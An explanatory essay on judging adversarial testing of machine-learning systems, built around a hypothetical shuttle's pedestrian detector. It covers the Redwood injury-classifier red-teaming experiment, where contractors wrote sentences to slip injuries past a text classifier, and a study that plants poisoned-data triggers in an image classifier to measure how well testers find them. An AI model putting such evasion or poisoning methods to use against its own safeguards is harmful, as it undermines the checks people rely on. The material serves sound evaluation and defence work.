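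The search's failure to defeat the real protection in 150 steps would be much better evidence if the same search had defeated a protection known to be weak. Molina-Markham and colleagues had a suitable one, a dummy that never raises an alert, and their scoring separated it from the real protection on many disturbances. But they don't report that the search succeeded against the dummy.

The experiment supports their criticism of fixed test sets more strongly. The dummy and the real protection scored alike on some disturbances, so a test set containing only those disturbances would have shown no difference. They conclude that evaluators must run a new search against each protection. Their tool is designed to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need if the attacker searched in a similar way. An attacker using a different method might need far fewer.

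### When retraining doubled the search time

The closest controlled experiment with human testers used text. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to reject any sentence that would add an injury to a story. Contractors then tried to write sentences that added an injury but that the classifier accepted. The team retrained the classifier on successful attacks in three rounds, first with sentences that contractors wrote unaided, then with automatic paraphrases of those, and finally with sentences that contractors wrote using a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

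The team then measured how long contractors took per success against each version. In the main comparison, which used the tool, they randomly assigned each contractor a version every working day without revealing which. Two other people checked that each sentence described an injury, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the mean times, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

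| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

For the main comparison, the team divided the total time, including time spent on failed attempts, by the number of successes. Retraining roughly doubled the search time, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Timing the original classifier with the tool and the retrained one without it would have shown a more than threefold increase, from 13 to 44 minutes. Using the tool only on the retrained classifier would have shown an increase from 20 to 26 minutes, making the improvement look small.

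The retrained classifier also resisted most of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions. The attacks that beat it worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that retraining removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones. All this is good evidence that the final version was harder to break by these methods.

The time taken to find a failure doubled, but this is not evidence that the classifier failed less often on ordinary text. The team also tested each version on about 100,000 randomly drawn examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. With so few misses, the true miss rate could have halved without the test detecting it.

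In a later post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that its first announcement had been too positive. After the team published the paper, one of the researchers used the tool for about 40 minutes to find a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10 per cent, low enough to accept the sentence.

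Most of the contractors' successes were borderline, such as a vague hint that someone's throat had been slit the day before. Redwood Research blamed the instructions, which asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury. So the 26-minute average mostly measured how long it took to find borderline failures. One person who set out to find a blatant failure did so in 40 minutes. A single success doesn't establish an average, but it shows that such a search can succeed within an afternoon.

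Many contractors had also found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. The team suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

Both problems could arise with the shuttle. If the developer pays for each failing input, testers have a reason to collect 0.35-second delays, which are easy to produce, and little reason to look for a person the detector never reports. If the developer retrains the detector on recordings of one colleague crossing one test track at sunset, it may mainly get better at detecting that colleague on that track. The next search there would take longer, but the risk to everyone else on the loop might not change.

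### Timed searches on images

No published study appears to have timed people searching for failures in a vision system before and after a repair. In the closest study, *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), 40 people trained in machine learning had two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes each to find kinds of image on which a model failed. Sixteen of them tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and counted a failure only when it detected none of the bicycles or signs in the picture. They found that it missed some that were partly hidden by snow.

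In one round, participants used a tool that suggested topics and retrieved images similar to the failures they had already found. In the other, they had only a text search over the same very large collection of web images. They found close to twice as many failures with the full tool, so the tool alone nearly halved the average time per failure. Twelve of the 40 participants found two or more distinct weaknesses with the full tool, compared with one participant without it.

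Gao and colleagues also repaired an image classifier by retraining it on 600 images from topics where it had failed. Its accuracy on new images of those topics rose from 72.6 to 91.2 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on a standard test set. But they did only one round of testing, so the study doesn't show whether failures would have taken longer to find in the repaired classifier.

A developer could run the missing experiment on a pedestrian detector. Testers would attack the spring and autumn versions in random order, in shifts of equal length, without knowing which was which. The developer would also run both versions on a large random sample of ordinary encounters. Without that sample, the experiment, like the text experiment, would not show whether the version that took longer to break also failed less often in use.

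### Hard to find and rarely met

The claim that good testers would have found a serious weakness sooner is partly reasonable, because testers tend to think first of conditions that are common on the road, such as low sun. But they can also find a rare weakness quickly and overlook a common one.

Suppose one detector misses people in 20 kinds of carnival costume. Testers think of costumes straight away, but almost nobody wears one on the loop. Another detector detects people in every costume but misses people in pale clothes during the second after the shuttle leaves the shadow of a railway bridge, while the camera is still adjusting to the light. The figures in the table are invented and are based on a fleet of 20 shuttles, each driving 200 kilometres a day and meeting a pedestrian in its path every 10 kilometres.

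| | Costume detector | Bridge detector |
|---|---|---|
| Failure regions | 20 | 1 |
| Chance that an encounter falls in each region | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Total failure probability | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Testers' discovery rate for each region | 0.1 per hour | 0.001 per hour |
| Average search time to the first failure | 30 minutes | 1,000 hours |
| Average time between failures in service | 34 years | 250 days |

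The bridge detector fails 50 times as often as the other detector, even though finding a failure in it takes 2,000 times as long. An assessor who compared the two by search time would therefore choose the one that fails more often.

The developer could reply that these figures are extreme, and that a weakness in common scenes will usually be easier to find than one in rare scenes. That is plausible for a detector nobody has tested before, but repairs weaken the connection between how common a weakness is and how easily testers find it. After each search the developer fixes what the testers found, so the remaining weaknesses are increasingly the ones that this kind of tester tends to miss. Later failures then take longer to find, even if the remaining weaknesses are just as common in traffic as the repaired ones were.

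### What to conclude from a search that found nothing

How much a fruitless search should reassure anyone depends on its detection power, the probability that it would have found a weakness of a given kind if the weakness were present. Call this *D*, and let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the weakness exists. The search finds nothing either because the weakness exists and the testers missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *D*), or because there was nothing to find, which has probability 1 − *p*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the weakness exists after all is

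*p*(1 − *D*) / [*p*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose the developer thinks the detector is as likely as not to have trouble with sudden changes of light, so *p* is 0.5. If detection power is 80 per cent, a fruitless search lowers the probability that the detector has this problem to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or 17 per cent. If detection power is 30 per cent, the probability falls only to 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5), or 41 per cent. The next table shows how the result also changes with the starting probability.

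| Probability before the search | After, with 30% detection power | After, with 80% detection power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 86% | 64% |

The hours spent testing matter only through their effect on detection power, *D*. If testers would find a particular weakness at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, *D* after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*λt*). After 200 hours, detection power is 80 per cent for a weakness that takes them 125 hours to find on average, 30 per cent for one that takes 560 hours, and 18 per cent for the bridge weakness, which takes 1,000 hours. A single search therefore has a different detection power for each weakness, and we can't calculate any of them from "200 hours of expert testing" alone.

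More hours of testing by people with the same ideas may add little. If only three in ten comparable teams would ever think of testing the moment after a bridge, detection power for that weakness can't exceed 30 per cent, however long one team works.

One objection to this calculation is that nobody knows the starting probability. The developer can respond by showing the result for a range of values, as in the table, and by looking at past releases. If testing had missed a serious weakness in three of the last five versions, and it was discovered only in service, a starting probability of 10 per cent would be hard to defend.

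The 17 per cent figure also applies to only one kind of weakness, whereas the developer concluded that the detector has no serious weakness at all. If there are ten possible kinds, and each independently has a 17 per cent chance of being present after the search, the chance that the detector has at least one is 84 per cent.

### Planting weaknesses to measure detection power

A developer can estimate detection power by planting weaknesses and counting how many the testers find, which software engineers call seeding. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 weaknesses in an image classifier by altering at most about one training image in 1,500 for each. One weakness made the classifier tend to label any photograph that contained a fork as a cicada. Others were triggered by a small picture pasted into the image, such as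 a smiley face, or by a change of texture over the whole image.

The pasted pictures and textures produced the wrong label in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, and ordinary objects such as forks and doughnuts did so in 31 to 43 per cent. The classifier's accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so routine testing would have given little sign of a problem.

Casper and colleagues used the planted weaknesses to evaluate tools meant to help people find faults in networks. They tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the classifier's answer. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the pasted picture, even when given an image that contained it. Tools that generate new images to provoke a chosen answer did better but still left much room for improvement. Testers could therefore spend many hours with a respected tool and be hardly more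 likely to find a failure.

For the shuttle, the developer could delete the labels in the training images for everyone with a yellow umbrella, so that the detector learns to ignore such people. A simpler method is to add a rule in the simulator that discards any detection of a person in a dark coat when the sun is less than five degrees above the horizon. The testers must not know which weaknesses the developer planted, or how many.

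If testers find eight of ten planted weaknesses, the estimated detection power is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 44 to 97 per cent. If the probability that a real weakness exists was 50 per cent before the search, the probability that one remains after a search finds nothing could be anywhere from about 2 to 36 per cent. Finding 40 of 50 would narrow this range to between 9 and 25 per cent, but testers would have to plant 40 more weaknesses.

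These figures apply to real weaknesses only if the planted ones are about as hard to find. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted associations particularly strongly, and caution that success at finding them is not a sufficient measure of a tool. People can also plant only the kinds of weakness they have thought of, which may again leave out the man with the mirror.

Failures from past service avoid part of this problem, because nobody had to invent them. The developer can restore old versions with weaknesses that earlier testing missed and that were discovered only on the road, then give those versions to testers who haven't heard about the failures. Suppose the testers find eight of ten planted umbrellas and coats in 200 hours, but only three of ten old service failures in the same time. The service failures are probably more like any still hidden in the autumn version,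 so the developer should use the 30 per cent figure and report 41 per cent instead of 17.

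## How much results depend on who or what is testing

If one team finds three of ten old service failures, another team given the same old versions of the detector might find one or six. Suppose the developer gives two testers 40 hours each with the autumn version, and one finds eleven failing inputs while the other finds two. The first tester may be more skilled, or she may have helped label the training images and know which kinds of pedestrian they lack. The developer may have paid her for each failing input and the other tester by the hour. Or she may have tested on clear evenings and he on cloudy ones.

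With only two testers, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from skill, knowledge of the system, incentives or luck, yet the developer should respond differently to each. If one tester did better because she knew the training images, every tester should have that knowledge. The developer can learn nothing from a difference caused by luck, such as a passing cloud.

### What luck alone can do

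If testers find failures at a constant average rate, luck alone can produce large differences in how long they take to find a first failure. For two testers with the same rate, the probability that one takes at least *r* times as long as the other is 2/(1 + *r*), so half the time one takes at least three times as long. The spring version of the shuttle's detector failed after two hours and the autumn version after nine, a ratio of 4.5. Two identical detectors, attacked by equally good testers, would produce a ratio at least that large 36 per cent of the time. If the developer measured the time taken to find ten failures in each version instead of one, luck would produce such a ratio less than once in 500 comparisons.

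Search results also depend on chance, because most search programs make random choices. A number called the seed fixes those choices, so the same program with the same settings searches differently for each seed. The greedy search that Awasthi and colleagues tried missed one kind of failure in half its runs. At that rate, running it with five seeds instead of one would reduce a developer's chance of missing that kind of failure entirely from about 50 per cent to about 3 per cent.

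Changing the random seed of an automated search is easy, so there is little excuse for reporting a single run. It is also easy to try 20 seeds and report only the quickest run. A new seed changes only the search's random choices, not its parameters or their ranges, so if those don't include a person carrying a mirror, no seed will produce one. A human search is harder to repeat because the tester remembers the first attempt, so the developer has to find more testers.

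### Experiments with human testers

In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, Myers (1978) had 59 highly experienced professionals test one small program, using seven methods between them. Results differed greatly from person to person, and the kinds of error people could detect also varied with the method. The best methods, judged by errors found and by cost, used pairs who tested independently and then pooled their findings. Long experience evidently doesn't make testers interchangeable. Measuring how much of the remaining difference is lasting skill would require testing the same people on several programs.

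Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012) ran a much larger set of experiments, reported in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*. They ran the same basic experiment eight times at four universities in Spain and Uruguay, with a total of 455 students. The students looked for seven planted faults in each of up to three short programs. In equivalence partitioning, they divided the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and tried examples from each. In branch testing, they chose inputs that would send the program both ways at every decision. In code reading, they worked out what the program did from its code and compared that with its specification.

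Every technique could detect every fault, so a perfect tester would have scored 100 per cent with any of them. The students averaged 79 per cent with equivalence partitioning, 78 per cent with branch testing and 47 per cent with code reading. Faults that were easy to find in one run of the experiment were sometimes hard to find in another, and the researchers found no pattern.

Skill and motivation may explain some of the differences between universities. Students with little programming experience did worse at branch testing, which requires reading code. At two universities, students had only a refresher course and the exercise hardly affected their grades. Students at both did worse at equivalence partitioning, and those at one also did worse at branch testing. At the other, students worked in pairs, which may have partly compensated. But poor training and weak motivation occurred together,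 so the experiment can't separate their effects, and Juristo and colleagues call these results signs rather than evidence. They saw no clear effect of time pressure, tiredness or the chance to swap information between sessions.

Knowledge of the system has greatly improved automated search, as when Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on a controller's earlier failures. Access also helps human testers. The engineer who found the low-sun failure in three runs was following a drop in the detector's confidence. A tester who could see only whether the shuttle braked would have seen two passes and had no reason to continue. Instructions also affect what testers find. The contractors in the Redwood experiment mostly produced borderline failures because their instructions steered them that way.

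### Whether testers find the same things

Two testers who find the same number of weaknesses may have found entirely different ones. Researchers have studied this most closely in usability evaluation, where evaluators look for product features that confuse users. A common measure is any-two agreement, the number of problems both evaluators found divided by the number at least one of them found, averaged over all pairs of evaluators. *The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies and found average agreement ranging from 5 to 65 per cent. Novice and experienced evaluators alike disagreed with one another, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

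Some of this disagreement arises because evaluators set users different tasks. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* reports that agreement averages about 17 per cent when little is controlled. But evaluators still disagree when they all look at the same material. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, four evaluators separately analysed the same four videotaped sessions and detected 93 problems in total. Only 20 per cent of these were detected by all four evaluators, and 46 per cent were detected by only one.

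The percentages don't apply to the shuttle. Usability evaluators largely decide for themselves what counts as a problem, which Hertzum and Jacobsen list as a cause of the disagreement, along with vague procedures and vague choices of task. The shuttle's testers have a 0.3-second rule, so they should agree much more often on whether a recording shows a failure. The rule doesn't help them decide what to try, and there they may differ as much as usability evaluators do. The software experiments also differ greatly from camera testing because they used small programs with written specifications. The work of Gao and colleagues on vision models is closer to the shuttle's case. Some of their participants found two or more distinct weaknesses, while most, using the same tool, found one or none. That is enough to reject the assumption that competent testers are interchangeable, but the developer can't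 infer from it how much results will vary between testers of a pedestrian detector.

High agreement between teams would not prove much either. Two teams that trained at the same company might both report failures involving low sun, dark coats and parked vans because everyone there knows to test for them. Their lists would match, but both would omit failures that neither team thought to look for, such as the one involving the mirror.

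### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists can still give an estimate of how many weaknesses remain. Ecologists use the method, called capture-recapture, to count fish by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one team finds 24 distinct weaknesses in the shuttle's detector and a second team, working separately, finds 20, with 8 in common. The second team has found 8 of the first team's 24, or a third. If it finds a third of all weaknesses, its 20 must be a third of the total:

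*N* = 24 × 20 / 8 = 60

Together the teams have found 24 + 20 − 8 = 36, which leaves an estimated 24 that neither found.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only eight shared weaknesses. A standard small-sample calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 44 to 92 for the total. The estimate also depends on which findings a reviewer counts as the same. If the reviewer decides that two of the eight matches are different weaknesses, the estimate rises to 80, with 42 unfound. If the reviewer accepts two more matches, it falls to 48, with 14 unfound. Hornbæk and Frøkjær compared the findings of 50 novice usability evaluators and found that individuals, teams and independent experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar. For the shuttle, the best rule is probably the one used for failure regions, which treats two failures as the same weakness if one fix corrects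 both, though the developer can apply it only after making the repairs.

A worse problem is that some weaknesses are easy for every team to find. Suppose the detector has 100 weaknesses, and both teams are certain to find five obvious ones, such as low sun. The first team also finds 19 of the other 95, and the second finds 15. If those finds are independent, the expected overlap among them is 19 × 15 / 95 = 3. The teams therefore report 24 and 20 weaknesses with 8 in common, as before, and the formula again gives 60. But 64 weaknesses remain unfound, rather than the 24 the formula implies, because the five obvious ones increased the overlap and made both teams look more thorough than they were. With seven obvious weaknesses, the same three counts would fit a total of 228.

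The estimate can also be too high. If one team specialises in weather and the other in clothing, they will find few of the same weaknesses, even if each finds nearly everything in its own area. If the teams have similar training, 24 is probably an underestimate of the weaknesses that remain. Even a correct count would not be a failure rate, which also depends on how often the shuttle would meet each weakness.

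### When a second method beats more of the first

The fact that spoils the capture-recapture estimate also limits what the developer gains by repeating a search. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, describe each method by how likely it is to miss each fault. Let *a* be the probability that one use of method A misses a particular weakness, and *b* the same for method B. Both vary from one weakness to the next. Averaged over all weaknesses, the chance that a weakness survives is

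two uses of A: mean of *a*² = (mean *a*)² + variance of *a*

one use of each: mean of *ab* = (mean *a*)(mean *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

If two uses of A were independent, the chance that both miss a weakness would be (mean *a*)². The variance can't be negative, so repeating a method always does worse than that, unless every weakness is equally hard for it. The first team mostly misses weaknesses that are hard for the method, so the second team will tend to miss them too. But the covariance is negative when the weaknesses that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and two different methods can then do better than independence would predict.

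Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on simulated railway signalling programs. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs, 27 by reading the code and 36 by running tests. In the second program, 94 per cent of the testers but only 15 per cent of the code readers missed one fault, while 28 per cent of the testers and 81 per cent of the readers missed another. The table gives the expected share of faults that would remain undetected.

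| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A pair made up of one code reader and one tester was best for both programs, even though code readers were better than testers and the covariance in Program 1 was slightly positive. Because the faults were planted, their number is known, so the data also provide a check on capture-recapture. Program 2 had eight faults. Applied to its average results, the formula gives an estimate of 6.0 faults for two testers, 6.7 for two code readers, and 9.2 for one of each.

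Using two different methods doesn't always find more weaknesses than using one method twice. Suppose method A has a 20 per cent chance of missing each weakness, and method B a 70 per cent chance. Using A twice leaves 4 per cent of the weaknesses, while using each method once leaves 14 per cent. In general, if the developer has no preference between using A twice and using B twice, and the methods differ in what they miss, then using each once is better than using either twice. The same holds if each weakness is weighted by how often it causes failures in use, which is closer to what matters on the loop.

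To apply this, the shuttle's developer has to choose amounts of work that seem equally valuable, perhaps four evenings on the test track and 10,000 simulator runs. The developer can plant weaknesses to check whether the two are about equal and whether they catch different things. With three such methods and money for five units of work, a split of two, two and one is better, according to the theory, than three, one and one, provided the developer is also indifferent between the methods in combination.

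Juristo and colleagues concluded that different people applying the same technique, either equivalence partitioning or branch testing, find more defects than one person applying both. So the developer might try a second track tester before teaching its current one to use the simulator.

### Whether one search program is tougher than another

Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, compare search programs that draw on the same set of possible tests and differ only in the order in which they run them. They prove that all such programs perform equally well on average if every possible system is equally likely. This limits a developer's ability to claim that its detector withstood a particularly demanding search program.

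Suppose, for example, that there are three scenes and a detector either passes or fails each, which makes eight possible detectors. Whichever scene a program tries first, four of the eight fail it. Two of the remaining four fail the second scene, whichever it is, and one of the last two fails the third. Choosing the next scene based on earlier results doesn't help, because a detector's result in one scene gives no information about its result in another.

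A real detector that fails with the sun at 2 degrees, however, will probably fail at 3 degrees too, which is why feedback helped Bernhard's searches. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't hold for their own driving example, because vehicles obey physics and traffic rules. The theorem does rule out a search order that is best against every system. In their example, a test program pushed a two-legged robot that had to keep walking. The side from which the robot was most vulnerable to pushes depended on its controller, so a search that quickly toppled it with one controller was slow with another. In one situation, the robot stayed up after a push of 20 newtons but fell after one of 10, so even trying the hardest pushes first can be a poor strategy.

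Testing programs may also differ in ability. Weng and colleagues tested two simulated driving systems against five programs that controlled the car in front. One drove at constant speed, one braked to a stop, one followed a fixed rule for cutting in and braking, one predicted the tested vehicle's path, and one was a neural network trained to cause collisions. The neural network caused a collision in about 41 per cent of its runs against either system, compared with 16 and 18 per cent for the cut-in rule.

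Yet for the vehicle that could change lanes, the cut-in rule caused unsafe outcomes in 7 per cent of starting situations where the neural network did not. In one of these, the other car began in the next lane, 10 metres ahead and travelling 15 metres a second faster. The neural network made this car cut in and brake too early, and the tested vehicle stopped safely. The rule made it wait before cutting in, which caused a crash.

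The paper therefore proposes a stricter definition. One way of testing is more aggressive than another only if the vehicle is safe against the second in every situation where it is safe against the first, and in some others too. By this definition, the cut-in rule was more aggressive than simple braking, up to a small statistical allowance. Neither the cut-in rule nor the neural network was more aggressive than the other.

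The study varied other vehicles' movements and did not test a camera, but the logic applies to any search for failures. Suppose a program makes the shuttle's detector fail in 40 per cent of its scenes, and expert testers make it fail in 10 per cent of theirs. If a retrained detector then withstands the program, the developer can't skip the expert tests because the detector passed the tougher one. The developer would first have to show that the program finds every failure the experts find.

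### What to record about the testers

"Experts tested the detector for 200 hours and found no failing input" omits almost everything a reader needs. A usable account for the shuttle might read as follows. Five testers worked separately for 40 hours each in November. All had tested camera systems before, but only two had worked on this detector. They could see its confidence scores and a list of past failures, but not the training images. The developer paid them by the hour, with a bonus for any pedestrian the detector never reported. Each found between two and seven of ten planted weaknesses, and together they found eight.

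An account of testing with a search program should likewise give the program's version and settings, the simulator, the range of each parameter, the number of runs and the result for every seed, including those that found nothing. If testers or programs find failures, the account should list each tester's or program's findings separately before pooling them, so that readers can calculate the overlap. It should also give the rule for deciding when two failures are the same weakness.

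These details let an assessor judge the result without having watched the tests. The five testers each found between two and seven planted weaknesses, so relying on any one tester would be risky. The dates show that nobody tested the detector in summer light.

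## What coverage measures show about the cases not tested

An assessor can spot the missing summer tests from the test dates, but most gaps in testing are harder to see. A coverage measure quantifies gaps by giving the share of a defined set of conditions or internal network states that the tests have exercised. For the shuttle, the set might be combinations of scene conditions in the ODD, neurons in the detector, or entries on a list of triggering conditions. A developer who reports 100 per cent coverage of one of these sets would like the assessor to conclude that few failures remain.

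### Combinations of scene conditions

Suppose the developer describes every scene by eight factors: the height of the sun, the weather, the road surface, the background, and the pedestrian's clothing, distance, movement and visible portion. Each factor has four values. That makes 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, and testing them all on the track at a dozen runs an evening would take about 15 years.

Pairwise testing, one of the methods Bernhard tried, only requires each pair of values from different factors to occur at least once. Eight factors with four values each form 28 pairs of factors, and each of these has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 28 × 16 = 448 pairs of values to cover. One scene covers 28 of them because it fixes a value for all eight factors. Sixteen scenes would cover them all if no pair of values repeated. With eight factors some repetition is unavoidable, but about 30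 well-chosen scenes are enough.

A smaller example has three factors with two values each, which makes eight combinations and 12 pairs of values.

| Test | Sun | Coat | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Black | Dry |
| 2 | Low | Pale | Wet |
| 3 | High | Black | Wet |
| 4 | High | Pale | Dry |

Tests 1 to 3 cover nine of the 12 pairs, or 75 per cent, and test 4 adds the other three. Suppose the shuttle's detector detects a black coat in front of a low sun, but not when a wet road also reflects the sun into the camera. It would pass all four tests, because none of them combines low sun, a black coat and a wet road.

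Pairwise testing therefore assumes that one or two factors are enough to cause any failure, whatever values the others have. If a failure needs three particular values together, the tests will include that combination only by chance. Cheng and colleagues (2018) generalised the measure as projection coverage. The developer chooses a number *k* and, for each set of *k* factors, counts how many combinations of their values the tests contain. Pairwise coverage is the case *k* = 2. The table shows how the coverage of the shuttle's 30 scenes changes as *k* rises.

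| Factors considered together (*k*) | Combinations of values | Fewest tests that could possibly cover them | Most that 30 tests could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 448 | 16 | 100% |
| 3 | 3,584 | 64 | 47% |
| 4 | 17,920 | 256 | 12% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.05% |

The same 30 tests give 100 per cent or 0.05 per cent coverage, depending on *k*. Readers cannot interpret a coverage figure unless the report also gives *k* and the list of factors.

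The little evidence available suggests that testing combinations of two factors may not be enough to find camera failures. In Bernhard's simulations, pairwise testing did no better than random choice. The weakness that evolutionary search found in the left-turn situation needed a combination of a slow pedestrian, a dark corner of the image and a sun less than one degree above the horizon.

The developer must also exclude impossible combinations, such as a high sun and lit street lamps, from the total, or no test set could reach 100 per cent. But the developer could exclude combinations that are merely hard to stage, such as heavy rain with low sun, in the same way, so an assessor should ask for the list of exclusions.

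Coverage measures also give the same weight to a combination that occurs every afternoon and one that occurs once a decade. Cheng and colleagues let the developer require more tests for some combinations than for others, which helps if someone knows which combinations need them. Gladisch and colleagues (2020) applied combinatorial testing to image collections. Used this way, it can identify which combinations of conditions a dataset lacks, and so what to record next, without any assumption about how failures arise.

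### Activity inside the network

Somebody has to choose the eight factors. Measures based on the network's internal activity appear to avoid that choice, because the set to cover comes from the network.

Testers of ordinary software often measure how many lines of code their tests have run. For a neural network this is almost useless, since nearly every image runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network, and it outputs a number for each image. Neuron coverage is

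(neurons whose output exceeds *t* on at least one test image) / (all neurons)

where *t* is a threshold that the tester chooses. Suppose a network has six neurons, and their outputs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are as follows for two test images.

| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon, grey coat | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sunset, black coat | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

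With a threshold of 0, the noon image activates A, B and E, so coverage is 50 per cent. The sunset image adds C and raises coverage to 67 per cent. With a threshold of 0.75, each image activates only A, and coverage is 17 per cent.

Neuron coverage was proposed as a measure because neurons that stay inactive during testing might be involved in behaviour that nobody has tested. In *DeepXplore*, a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that much remained untested. The paper's tool then altered images to activate more neurons and make similar networks give different answers.

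In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked whether raising neuron coverage leads to more or better failures. They took two standard attack methods, which make small changes to pixels until a network gives a wrong answer, and added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly across a layer. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks, two of which steer a car from camera images.

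They then compared coverage with the share of attacks that succeeded, for 64 combinations of network, attack method and threshold. The correlation was strong and positive in two and negative in 33. For the steering networks, it never rose above 0.30. Higher coverage went with less natural images in 44 of 64 comparisons. Raising coverage also tended to push networks towards particular answers. In one balanced set of digits, 45 per cent of the answers were "8" after the search raised coverage, because eights activate more neurons than most digits do.

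The experiment has a weakness, because the added term competes with the attack. Attacks succeeded 65 per cent of the time on average without the term, and only 35 per cent at its highest weight. Some of the negative correlations may come from that competition. The results are good evidence against using neuron coverage to steer a search, but weaker evidence against using it to compare two sets of ordinary recordings. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't claim that the measure is useless. Another problem is that coverage depends heavily on the threshold. On the original images, average coverage was 86 per cent with a threshold of 0 and 1.2 per cent with a threshold of 0.75.

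Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended an earlier study, using four image datasets and nine networks. They retrained networks on test images that had raised coverage and, separately, on test images that had left it unchanged. The two groups of retrained networks did not differ significantly in robustness. If coverage identified the more informative tests, the networks retrained on the coverage-raising images should have been more robust. Gradient-based attacks, which calculate the pixel changes that would increase a network's error most, also found more failures than coverage-guided searches.

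But the two kinds of search found different failures. Retraining on images from either one did not repair the failures found by the other, even when Yang and colleagues restricted both to the same kind of image change. By the reasoning of Littlewood and colleagues, a coverage-guided search may be worth running alongside a stronger one, though its coverage figure would still provide little evidence about what both had missed.

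### Surprise and later measures

According to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), surprise adequacy is based on the idea that good tests should be surprising compared with the training set. Published versions measure surprise in several ways, including how unlikely the network's internal activity on a test image is, given its activity on the training images. A simplified version measures the distance between the network's activity on the test image and its activity on the training images.

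Suppose the outputs of two neurons are 0.6 and 0.5 for a new image of a pedestrian, and 0.3 and 0.1 for the most similar training image. The surprise is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. To turn surprise into coverage, the tester sets a range and divides it into buckets, such as five between 0 and 1. If four test images have surprises of 0.05, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.50, they fall into three of the five buckets, which is 60 per cent coverage. A fifth image much like the first would not raise the coverage. If the tester had set the upper limit at 2 and kept buckets of the same width, the same four images would give 30 per cent.

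Surprise can help a developer choose which recordings to label, but an unsurprising image isn't necessarily safe. When someone carries a tall mirror across the road and it reflects empty tarmac, the network's activity may closely resemble its activity on an empty road. The image would then score low on surprise even though the shuttle fails to brake.

Some refinements of these measures divide each neuron's output range into sections and count the sections that tests reach. Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced Neural Coverage, which drops thresholds and sections and instead measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, singly and together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, a critical review by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), shows that this creates a new problem.

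For one neuron, Neural Coverage is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The final value is 62.5 if the +5 and −5 tests come first and 100 if they come last.

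To test whether image order matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times and recalculated the measure each time. The lowest value was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest, although the images were the same. They also found that a network's last layer contributed over 89 per cent of the total, so the measure reflects little of the rest of the network. Because the measure has no maximum, developers can't use it to calculate what proportion remains untested.

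Their broader objection, which applies to every measure here, is that coverage differs from the ability to find faults. A test set may find many failures with little coverage if it contains only difficult edge cases, or few failures with broad coverage if its cases are easy. They recommend judging coverage measures by how the measures respond to real or artificially planted faults, much as the shuttle's developer would plant weaknesses to measure how well its testers detect them.

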